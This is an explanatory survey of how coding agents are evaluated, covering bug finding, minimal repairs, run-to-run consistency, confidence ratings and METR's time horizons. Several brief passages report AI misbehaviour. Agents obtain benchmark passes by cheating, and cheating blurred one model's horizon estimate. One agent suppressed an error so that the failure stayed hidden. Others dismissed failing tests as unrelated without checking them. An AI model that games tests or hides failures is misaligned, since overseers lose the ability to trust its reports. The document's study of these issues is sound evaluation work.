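More recent agents report mostly real bugs, but rarely the ones that maintainers fix. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller et al., 2026) took 20 repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025 and identified 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents auditing a whole repository at once found under 1% of these bugs. Giving each session a small group of files raised the share about tenfold. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, finding 20.8% of the bugs. It submitted 8,285 reports and cost $1,185 to run.

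At most 8.1% of any model's reports matched a bug on the list, but a panel of models judged about 85% of a sample of the reports to be valid. People who graded some of the same reports agreed with the panel 93% of the time when both reached a verdict. The match rate, which would suggest many false alarms by SM-100's standards, is low partly because the list is incomplete. Maintainers keep fixing old bugs for years, so only an estimated 26–47% of even a perfect bug finder's reports would have matched.

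The agents also reported more faulty arithmetic and comparisons than the maintainers did, and fewer cases in which the code failed to handle a permitted input. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would remain unfixed for at least a decade. Two of the four researchers work for LogicStar.ai, which builds bug-fixing agents, though these results don't reflect well on such products.

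An evaluator therefore needs to know what share of the reports are true and what share are worth fixing. Even if 85% were valid, 8,285 reports would include about 1,200 false ones. *AnyPoC* (2026) proposes that an agent turn each suspected bug into a test that triggers it, which would reduce the checking work. The tests need checking too, because a model may produce one that only appears to demonstrate a bug.

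### Locating the fault and explaining its cause

Programmers often locate a fault with a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so they can inspect its values. Microsoft's *debug-gym* (2025) gave agents the standard Python debugger and concluded that even agents using the strongest models were "far from being proficient debuggers".

Current agents have little trouble locating faults in small programs. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) planted one-line faults in solutions to programming puzzles and found that agents had near-maximum accuracy, leaving little room for a debugger to improve it. The SWE-Explore results reported by The Decoder showed that full-sized repositories are harder.

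A running system can fail because of something outside the program's code, such as a network setting or a full disk. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) contains 59 incidents on Kubernetes, software that runs and manages programs across many machines. For each incident, the agent receives saved alerts, logs, measurements and a map of how the system's parts connect, and it has to list the parts that caused the failure. In one incident, users can't reach a website's front end, and the agent has to trace the problem to a network rule that blocks access.

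An agent that misses any of the causes scores zero. If it finds them all, its score is the percentage of the causes it listed that are correct. For example, if two settings together caused an outage, an agent that names only those two scores 100%, one that also names two symptoms scores 50%, and one that names just one of the settings scores zero. The rule is strict because fixing only one of two causes may leave the system down.

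The published score is an average over all incidents, with three attempts at each. A score of 50% could mean that the agent diagnosed half the incidents perfectly, or that it found every cause but half the causes it listed for each incident were wrong. A team choosing an agent should also ask for the share of perfect diagnoses.

When the ITBench-AA benchmark launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47% and GPT-5.5 scored 46%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.2%, Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%. With 59 incidents, the margin of error can be as large as 13 points, so the order of those three could be due to chance.

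Longer investigations did not produce better answers. GPT-5.5 took an average of 31 steps per incident, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%. Models that kept investigating tended to add symptoms to their lists. The agents worked from saved records, so they couldn't test an explanation by changing a setting and watching what happened. IBM, which supplied the incidents and the correct answers, sells software for managing IT systems and has an interest in showing that the work is difficult.

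### Repairing a fault without rewriting the program

An agent can fix a one-line fault by rewriting the whole function around it. The tests may pass, but a reviewer then has to read 40 changed lines instead of one. The new version may also lose behaviour that no test covers, such as a special case for guests who arrive after midnight.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of how well an agent finds and fixes faults. Edit precision is the share of the changed lines that the repair needed, and bug-level recall is the share of the bugs that the agent fixed.

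| Repair | Lines changed | Bugs fixed | Edit precision | Bug-level recall | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the two faulty lines | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% | Pass |
| Rewrite 20 lines | 20 | 2 | 10% | 100% | Pass |
| Change only one of the faulty lines | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% | Fail |

A benchmark scored only by tests gives the first two repairs equal scores and the last one nothing. Zhu and colleagues credit each fix separately by inserting it into a copy of the program in which all the other bugs are already fixed, then running the tests. The published precision scores are slightly more lenient than the table because they allow up to two extra lines per bug if the agent's fix depends on them.

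The main test set contains 5,751 programs in which language models had planted one to four single-line bugs. The models under test had instructions to change as little as possible.

| Model | Programs that pass the tests | Edit precision | Bug-level recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
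| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |

The four models are within 4 points of each other on the tests, but up to 32 points apart on precision. Their precision on everyday bugs may be higher, because the team removed 1,838 programs that most models repaired perfectly. The scoring also somewhat understates recall for models that rewrite a lot, because it can't always match a rewritten passage to the bug it fixed.

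Newer models differ in the same way. On a smaller set with longer bugs, GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 84.3% of programs, with 60.9% precision, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 75.8%, with 77.8% precision. On these results, a team that reviews every patch might prefer Claude Opus 4.7 despite its lower pass rate.

Without the instruction to make small changes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%. Letting models see the test results and try again raised their pass rates but not their precision, and even Claude Code's precision was only about 50%.

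Unnecessary edits can also add bugs. Zhu and colleagues examined failed repairs that contained some correct edits. In 39.2% of them, the model had fixed every original bug but introduced a new one that made the tests fail.

### Repairs that miss effects elsewhere

Changing too little can be just as harmful, and in a large system it is easy to do. In April 2026, an engineer writing for the CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine real bug reports from the Kubernetes project, which has millions of lines of code. The agent worked in three set-ups that differed in how it could search the code, and had five minutes per bug. The engineer compared each patch with the human programmers' pull request and graded it from 0 to 4 on each of five questions:

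- whether it changed the right files
- whether it made the change in the right place in the code
- whether it respected how the parts of the system work together
- whether it updated the tests or added useful ones
- whether it made all the related changes

The most common failure was an incomplete fix. In one case, the code sorted the same records in two places, and an agent corrected the sorting in only one. In another, the proper fix was to pass an error on to the calling code and change that code to handle it. In all three set-ups, the agent instead suppressed the error where it arose, which removed the symptom but hid the failure from the rest of the system.

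The quality of the bug report mattered more than how the agent searched. When a report named the file, the function and the expected behaviour, all three set-ups did well. A benchmark with detailed reports may therefore overstate how well an agent will handle the vague reports most users write. Nine bugs and one grader are too few for reliable scores, and more time might have helped. A team can still use the same five questions to grade patches to its own code.

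### Whether agents notice their own mistakes

A bug that an agent has just introduced comes with no report. To test whether agents avoid such bugs, Patel and colleagues collected 212 pairs of pull requests in which the first introduced a defect and the second repaired it, typically about three months later. In one pair, a contributor changed how the testing tool Pytest recognises a project's private set of packages. The change passed review, but 23 days later it turned out to break Pytest for people using a different package manager.

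The agent receives only the first task. Hidden tests then check whether it made the requested change and whether it avoided the later defect. On average, eleven models made the change in 60.7% of attempts but made it without the defect in only 14.8%, or about a quarter of the attempts that completed the task. Claude Opus 5 did best, making the change without the defect in 24.5% of attempts.

Most of the defects were easy to repair once known. Given a description of the defect and the human-written code that contained it, five of the models repaired it 91.2% of the time. The same five had avoided it in only 19.9% of attempts. One defect needed only a one-line fix, yet all 11 models introduced it.

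The benchmark includes only defects that human programmers introduced and reviewers missed, so the original programmers would all score zero. The agents' results therefore don't show that agents are less careful than people.

Asking agents to look for problems helped some of them. An instruction to consider unstated edge cases raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of defect-free success from 18.4% to 31.6%, with little effect on how often it made the requested change. The same instruction lowered both rates for Claude Sonnet 5. Having Claude Opus 5 review its finished patch raised its rate of defect-free success from 24.5% to 35.9%, but it made the requested change in only 68.4% of tasks, down from 77.8%. A team that adds a self-review step should check that the step doesn't break working code.

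Mistakes do more harm when an agent builds on them. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents develop 73 features in stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. Nobody told the agents whether a stage had passed its hidden tests. They passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but the complete feature worked at the end in only 28.5% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer, completed fewer than half of the features.

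Agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Agents got the next stage's new behaviour right 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% of the time after a failed one. Harder features explain only part of this difference, since the gap was nearly as large when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature.

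The agents' own tests were a weak predictor of whether their code would pass the hidden tests. The hidden tests for the new behaviour passed 52.7% of the time when an agent's last test had passed, and 45.2% of the time when it had failed. Agents usually dismissed a failing test as unrelated or as an old problem, but they had run the test on the earlier code to check in only 7% of those cases. The study comes from Tencent, which also develops one of the ten models and uses the benchmark to improve it.

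Even when an agent notices an error, it may pursue the wrong explanation. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that further repairs rarely help once a recovery attempt has run longer than successful ones usually do. It recommends that agents check the diagnosis before they continue repairing, and that harnesses limit the length of each attempt.

### Testing recovery with less and less help

A typical debugging benchmark measures how well an agent repairs a fault that someone else has found and described. Autonomous work requires something closer to recovering from its own mistakes. A high score is therefore a good reason to give the agent reported bugs, but much weaker evidence that it can build on its own code overnight.

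A team can measure the difference by giving the agent its own faulty patches with varying amounts of help. Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of feedback, and the hotel chain could test its agent at each level on 50 of these patches. The results might look like this.

| What the agent learns about its faulty patch | Patches it repairs |
|---|---|
| How to fix it | 96% |
| Which behaviour is wrong | 88% |
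| Only that something is wrong | 70% |
| Nothing | 16% |

The 16% is the best guide to how the agent would perform unsupervised. The jump to 70% suggests that even an automatic alarm that reports only that something has failed would help a great deal, so the chain might gain more from better tests and monitoring than from a better model.

The team should also include some correct patches, because an agent that rewrites every patch would still repair many faulty ones. If the agent changes 20 of 50 correct patches and breaks five, those five count against the eight faulty patches it repaired without help.

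## Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

If the hotel chain's agent repaired 44 of its 50 faulty patches on Monday and 44 on Tuesday, but failed on a different six each day, its success rate would be 88% both times, although it would have repaired only 38 of the patches on both days. An evaluator has to give an agent the same tasks repeatedly to find out how many it completes every time.

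Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. An evaluator who runs the task *n* times and sees *c* successes can estimate three measures.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Estimate from *n* runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success (pass@1) | One attempt succeeds | *p* | *c*/*n* |
| pass@k | At least one of *k* attempts succeeds | 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ | 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) |
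| pass^k | All *k* attempts succeed | *p*ᵏ | C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) |

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

If an agent completes a task in three of five runs, there are ten ways to pick two of those runs. Both runs succeed in three of the ten pairs, so pass^2 is 30%. At least one succeeds in nine, so pass@2 is 90%. Putting the observed success rate of 60% into the simpler formulas, p^k and 1 − (1 − p)^k, would give 36% and 84%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. The shortcut also overestimates pass^k.

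The customer-service benchmark *τ-bench* (2024) proposed pass^k for work that requires consistency. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business-management software, reports pass^5 and leaves out pass@k because engineers want an agent to work when they ask it to.

Two agents can have the same average success rate but differ widely on the other measures. For example, Agent A might always solve the same eight of ten tasks, while Agent B solves each of the ten 80% of the time.

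| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@3 | 80% | 99% |
| pass^3 | 80% | 51% |

Agent B is better for a programmer who can check three patches and pick a good one. A company that installs every patch would do better with Agent A, once it has learned which kinds of task to withhold from the agent. Both agents would score about 80% on a single run of the benchmark, so that score wouldn't show the difference between them.

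### How far scores fall on current benchmarks

On SWE Atlas, the 284-task suite from May 2026, Raghavendra and colleagues found that scores fell two- to threefold from pass@3 to pass^3. GPT-5.4 in Codex averaged 43.5% but completed 29.2% of the tasks in all three runs. If it had a 43.5% chance of solving each task, its pass^3 would have been about 8%. The actual figure is much higher because the agent solves some tasks almost every time and others almost never, which makes it more like Agent A than Agent B.

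Agents with similar average scores on SWE Atlas can also differ in consistency. Claude Opus 4.6 in the minimal harness and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code both averaged about 32%, but their pass^3 scores were 21.1% and 14.4%.

Newer models show the same pattern. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 tasks that practising engineers wrote for codebases they knew. *GameLogicBench* (2026) tests whether agents can program the rules of video games.

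| Benchmark | Model | Runs per task | Average success | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 23.4% | 36% | 15% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 26.6% | 47% | 9% |
| GameLogicBench | GLM-5.2 | 3 | 34.7% | 48.6% | 22.2% |
| GameLogicBench | Kimi-K3 | 3 | 34.7% | 51.4% | 15.3% |

Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra on average success and on tasks solved at least once, but GPT-6 Astra had more tasks that it solved in every run. The figures count a run as a success only if it earned full credit, and they are low partly because Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that current models found hard. They also discarded and repeated runs that reached the step or output limit, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5. A user would count running out of steps as a failure, so consistency in practice may be lower.

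Consistency can improve quickly from one model to the next. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 10 of 29 game-development tasks in all three attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so for one. Rabanser and colleagues found much slower progress in agents doing other kinds of work, though the *CUA-SWE* result comes from only 29 tasks.

In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied the most of the seven models, but its overall score was the most stable because good and bad luck on different tasks cancelled out. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range model five times on 32 scenarios. The overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, but half of the scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

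### Why identical runs end differently

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and every token affects the ones that follow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from six combinations of model and harness. Runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their text.

In one Django task, two runs matched for 93 tokens. One then proposed to search for a particular class, searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place. The other proposed to check the Django source code, searched a whole directory, studied the code more carefully and fixed the issue. Both runs used the setting meant to remove randomness, but it only delays the divergence because small rounding and scheduling differences remain in the software that runs the model.

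Scores for the same agent varied by 2.2–6.0 percentage points from one run of the benchmark to another, so a reported improvement of 2 points may be luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator must run the whole benchmark about nine times per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point improvement, and about 36 times for a 1-point improvement. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) also found that telling agent set-ups apart takes tens of runs of each.

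The harness can affect consistency even when average success hardly changes. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared agents given a plain command line with agents also given simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files. Each agent attempted each of 65 repair tasks ten times. The added tools raised pass^9 from 2.0% to 9.4% for Qwen3Coder-30B and from 25.2% to 28.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Xu and colleagues think the tools helped by preventing malformed commands and broken edits, which were more common in the weaker model.

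### Counting tests instead of runs

The pass@k formula works only if *n* is the number of separate runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang et al., August 2026) describes a mistaken version that sets *n* to the number of tests in a single run. In its example, two agents each make one attempt and pass 40% of their tests.

The first agent's patch passes four of ten tests. With *k* = 5, the formula gives 1 − C(6, 5)/C(10, 5) = 1 − 6/252 = 0.976. The second agent's patch passes two of five tests. Choosing five tests always includes the two that passed, so the formula gives 1.000. Both patches failed most of their tests but received perfect or nearly perfect scores, because the formula calculates the chance that five randomly chosen tests include at least one that passed, not how often the agent completes the task.

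In a simulation of three agents, the mistaken version gave scores of 0.96–0.98, and the correct one gave 0–0.125. Jiang and colleagues call the correct version "reliability@k", but it measures the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, so measuring whether an agent succeeds every time requires pass^k instead.

Because repeated runs are expensive, Jiang and colleagues also tried to predict the score from repeated runs using a single run. They multiplied the share of tests passed by a penalty for breaking working code and a score for using few tools. The result had a rank correlation of 0.417 with the score from repeated runs, below the 0.70 minimum they had set for a usable substitute. These agents were simulated too, so another shortcut might work better on real ones, but an evaluator would first have to test it against repeated runs.

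### Agents that are consistently wrong

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and compared their consistency across runs on three measures: variation in the number of steps (the standard deviation divided by the average), similarity of the commands, and similarity of the finished patches. A similarity of 1 means the commands or patches were identical.

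| Model | Variation in steps | Similarity of commands | Similarity of patches | Runs that fixed the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.7% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 30.3% | 0.07 | 0.29 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.1% | 0.12 | 0.31 | 18% |

The three kinds of consistency were largely unrelated. Variation in the number of steps had a correlation of 0.14 with differences in commands and no positive correlation with differences in patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the steadiest number of steps and fixed the most issues, but its patches varied the most. Mehta writes that its patches were the most consistent, but the paper's own figures contradict this. Different patches can all be correct, so variation between them is not necessarily a fault.

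Agents can also fail in the same way every time. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 of its runs, but on 19 of the 50 tasks all five patches were wrong. The same happened on 33 tasks for Llama 4 Maverick, seven for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The wrong patches for a task were much more alike than patches for unrelated tasks, which suggests that the model misunderstood the issue in the same way each time. In one case, the correct fix was to remove an automatic data conversion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the conversion and added a warning about it in all five runs, and GPT-5 misinterpreted the issue in the same way.

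All four models failed the same eight tasks in every run. Some of these may be among the benchmark's faulty tasks, but a team still can't treat agreement between runs as evidence that a patch is right. If it ran GPT-5 five times and installed the most common solution, it would install a wrong patch for those 19 tasks.

### How many runs it takes to show high reliability

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row, so a perfect record over five runs is weak evidence of high reliability.

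To support a claim that an agent's success rate is at least *r*, an evaluator needs a test record that an agent with a lower rate would be unlikely to achieve. If the agent never fails, 95% confidence requires enough runs, *n*, that *r*ⁿ is at most 0.05.

| Success rate to support | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If one run fails, demonstrating a 99% success rate takes 473 runs instead of 299. Mehta's runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost an average of $3.26 each, so 299 runs would cost about $970 and 2,995 would cost about $9,800, excluding the cost of checking the patches. A new model or harness would need its own set of runs.

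The runs also have to be representative of the work. If the agent fixes the same date bug 299 times, the hotel chain learns only that the agent can fix that bug. To make a claim about small repairs in general, the chain needs 299 different small repairs chosen at random. Running 100 repairs three times each would not be enough.

Errors in the tests matter more as the target success rate rises. If the tests wrongly fail 1% of correct patches, even a flawless agent has only about a 5% chance of passing 299 runs in a row. If they accept half of the incorrect patches, 299 passes in a row support a true success rate of only about 98%. Passes obtained by cheating would weaken the evidence further. A benchmark with as many broken tasks as SWE-bench Pro can't show 99% reliability, no matter how many times the agent is run.

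### How errors build up over a long task

Suppose an agent must get all 20 steps of a task right. If each step has an independent 99% chance of success, the agent completes the task 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. At 95% per step, this falls to 36%. To complete the task 99% of the time, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time. Longer tasks give the agent more chances to make an error, which is one reason its time horizon is shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%.

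This calculation gives too low a success rate for an agent that corrects its mistakes. If the agent repairs half of its errors before they do harm, its chance of success per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and its chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%.

Errors can also share a cause. Suppose an agent misreads the request 5% of the time, gets every step wrong when it does, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Each step then succeeds 95% of the time, and so does the whole task. If errors were independent, the same success rate per step would give a 20-step task only a 36% chance of success.

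In other cases, one error makes the next more likely. In Wang and colleagues' staged tasks, for example, agents built on their own faulty code. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, found that results varied most on complex tasks involving several applications. It attributes this to the larger number of decisions, which gives an early difference more chances to grow.

The number of steps an agent takes is a poor predictor of failure. In Mehta's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 53 steps and GPT-5 averaged 11, but Claude fixed more issues. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, runs with more steps scored about as well as shorter runs by the same model. Many steps only read a file or run a test, so a mistake in one may do little harm, and an extra test may catch an earlier error. So a team should measure success on whole tasks of the length it plans to delegate, rather than calculate it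 from the success rate of single steps.

### Whether rewording the request changes the result

The hotel's programmer might ask the agent to "fix departure dates that cross into the next month", while a receptionist might write that "late-January bookings show the wrong checkout date". A dependable agent should fix the fault either way. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by generating five rewordings of each task. They divided the success rate on the reworded tasks by the rate on the originals and capped the result at 100%.

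Rewording affected some models much more than others, although the latest ones generally did somewhat better. Most models handled faulty tools and changes such as renamed data fields well. In coding work, the repository may give an agent enough information to make up for an unclear request.

The ratio can hide changes on individual tasks. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed, the ratio is still 100%. An evaluator should therefore compare results task by task and run each wording several times, so that ordinary variation between runs isn't mistaken for an effect of the wording. The evaluator should also check that each rewording describes the same task.

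The identity that instructions give an agent may affect whether it succeeds. Jiang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same ten tasks in two set-ups that differed only in that identity. The chance of at least one success in five attempts was 98.8% in one set-up and 79.3% in the other. Ten tasks are too few to establish how large this effect usually is.

### Whether an agent's confidence predicts failure

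An agent that fails one time in five is easier to use if it can flag the patches that are likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task and measured two properties of those ratings.

Calibration is how closely an agent's confidence matches its success rate. If an agent is 80% confident in each of 100 patches and 80 are correct, its calibration is perfect. But because its confidence is the same for every patch, a reviewer can't use it to tell which 20 are wrong.

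Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence ratings separate successes from failures. It is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 50% is no better than guessing. An agent that rates every correct patch 70% and every wrong one 60% has perfect discrimination but poor calibration. Its ratings are still useful to a reviewer, who can check just the patches rated 60%.

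Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, especially the Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on general assistant work, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A developer's claim of better calibration is therefore not enough for a team that wants to use a model's confidence to choose which patches to review.

Faulty grading can make an agent look overconfident, because a correct answer that the benchmark marks as wrong counts as a confident mistake. When Rabanser and colleagues removed customer-service tasks with known errors, measured calibration improved for most agents.

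Coding agents also have trouble recognising when to leave code alone. Mehta gave the four models bug reports for faults that were already fixed, and each model edited the correct code in 60–90% of runs.

A team can test whether an agent's confidence ratings are useful by recording them before anyone runs the hidden tests. Suppose the hotel chain's agent submits 100 patches, 20 of them bad, and a reviewer has time to check 30. If the 30 with the lowest confidence include 18 of the bad patches, only two remain among the other 70. If they include six, about as many as a random selection would, 14 bad patches remain and the ratings haven't helped.

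## Measuring the length of task an agent can finish

The hotel's agent might fix a one-line date bug on every attempt but usually fail when asked to rebuild the invoicing system. A success rate therefore means little unless we know how long the task is. METR's time horizon combines success rate and task length. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

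### Timing people, then agents

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections:

- SWAA has 66 single steps that take a person 1–30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names.
- HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take from one minute to about 30 hours. In a nine-minute task, the agent repairs the input files for a molecular simulation.
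- RE-Bench has seven research problems in machine learning that each take about eight hours.

METR first pays people to do the tasks. The testers average about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If two testers finish in one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, not two and a half. When METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

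METR then uses a small separate set of tasks to choose a harness that suits the model. It runs the agent on every task in the main set, typically six to eight times each, and counts each run as a pass or a fail. Software and human reviewers look for passes the agent got by cheating. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

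The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same distance as going from eight to 16. The curve is an S-shaped one called a logistic curve, and it gives the chance of success, *p*, on a task of length *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Fitting the formula gives two numbers for each agent, *h*, the task length at which *p* = 1/2 (the 50% horizon), and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble each other, so that 20 versions of one puzzle don't dominate the result. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate *p*: *t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

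### A worked example

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours. These two points determine the curve (β is about 0.86), which gives the task length for any other success rate.

| Success rate | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task | 16 hours | 3.2 hours | 75 minutes | 31 minutes | 5 minutes |

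On the same curve, the agent has a 64% chance of finishing an eight-hour task and a 36% chance of finishing a 32-hour one. The success rate declines gradually with task length, so the agent will sometimes finish tasks much longer than its horizon and fail much shorter ones.

A 16-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by the time a person would need to finish it. People often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and they can also run all night on tasks they will never finish.

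METR's tasks come mainly from three technical fields, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do half of all the jobs that take a person 16 hours. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A thousand separate one-hour problems also don't make a 1,000-hour task, because each can be solved without the others.

Even within METR's tasks, an agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it estimated at the time to be about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

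### Why METR does not publish a 99% horizon

A company that installs patches without review would care most about the 99% horizon, in the last column of the table. METR says it doesn't report this figure because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. It adds that the result would depend much more on the choice of method and on any broken tasks.

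The five-minute estimate in the example comes from extending a curve determined largely by other data, so small changes in that data change the estimate a lot. If the 80% horizon were a quarter of the 50% horizon instead of a fifth, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes, and if it were a sixth, about two and a half minutes.

In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR shows how this can happen with a real model. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, but a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on them. Fitting the curve to those few failures makes the whole curve shallower. METR changed every failure in Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Using these rounded figures in the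 formula, the 99% horizon rises from well under a minute to about four minutes.

### The record from 2019 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released since 2019 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months, which means it a little more than tripled each year. The best model in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The first four rows below come from that release. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a March essay by a METR employee.

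| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The new suite lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, which made the trend steeper. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one. Since 2024, it was 89 days. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the originals, so part of this apparent acceleration comes from the change of tasks.

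By then, few of the test tasks were still hard for the best agents. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and concludes that METR had to build much longer ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The GPT-5.6 Sol estimate, which cheating had made so uncertain, came a month later.

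METR published its next major update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results for public models on work related to AI research, and reported that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a suite with far longer and more open-ended tasks than before. The exponential trend had continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

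A doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is a tenfold increase each year. This doubling time falls between the 89 and 131 days that METR calculated in January using two different starting dates. The update is therefore good evidence that fast growth continued, but not that it sped up or slowed down.

The results were different on open-ended tasks, such as designing new AI evaluations for METR's researchers. A year earlier, models' designs had been "clearly below the bar". Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. There are few of these tasks, and someone has to judge each answer, so researchers can't yet calculate a horizon comparable with the one for coding.

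### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

A horizon of 12 hours depends mostly on tasks near that length, and the January suite had few of them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. The upper end of its interval reached 66 hours because there were only five tasks it never solved.

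The suite has so few long tasks that a handful can change the estimate substantially. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed its strong results on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this kind of optimisation problem.

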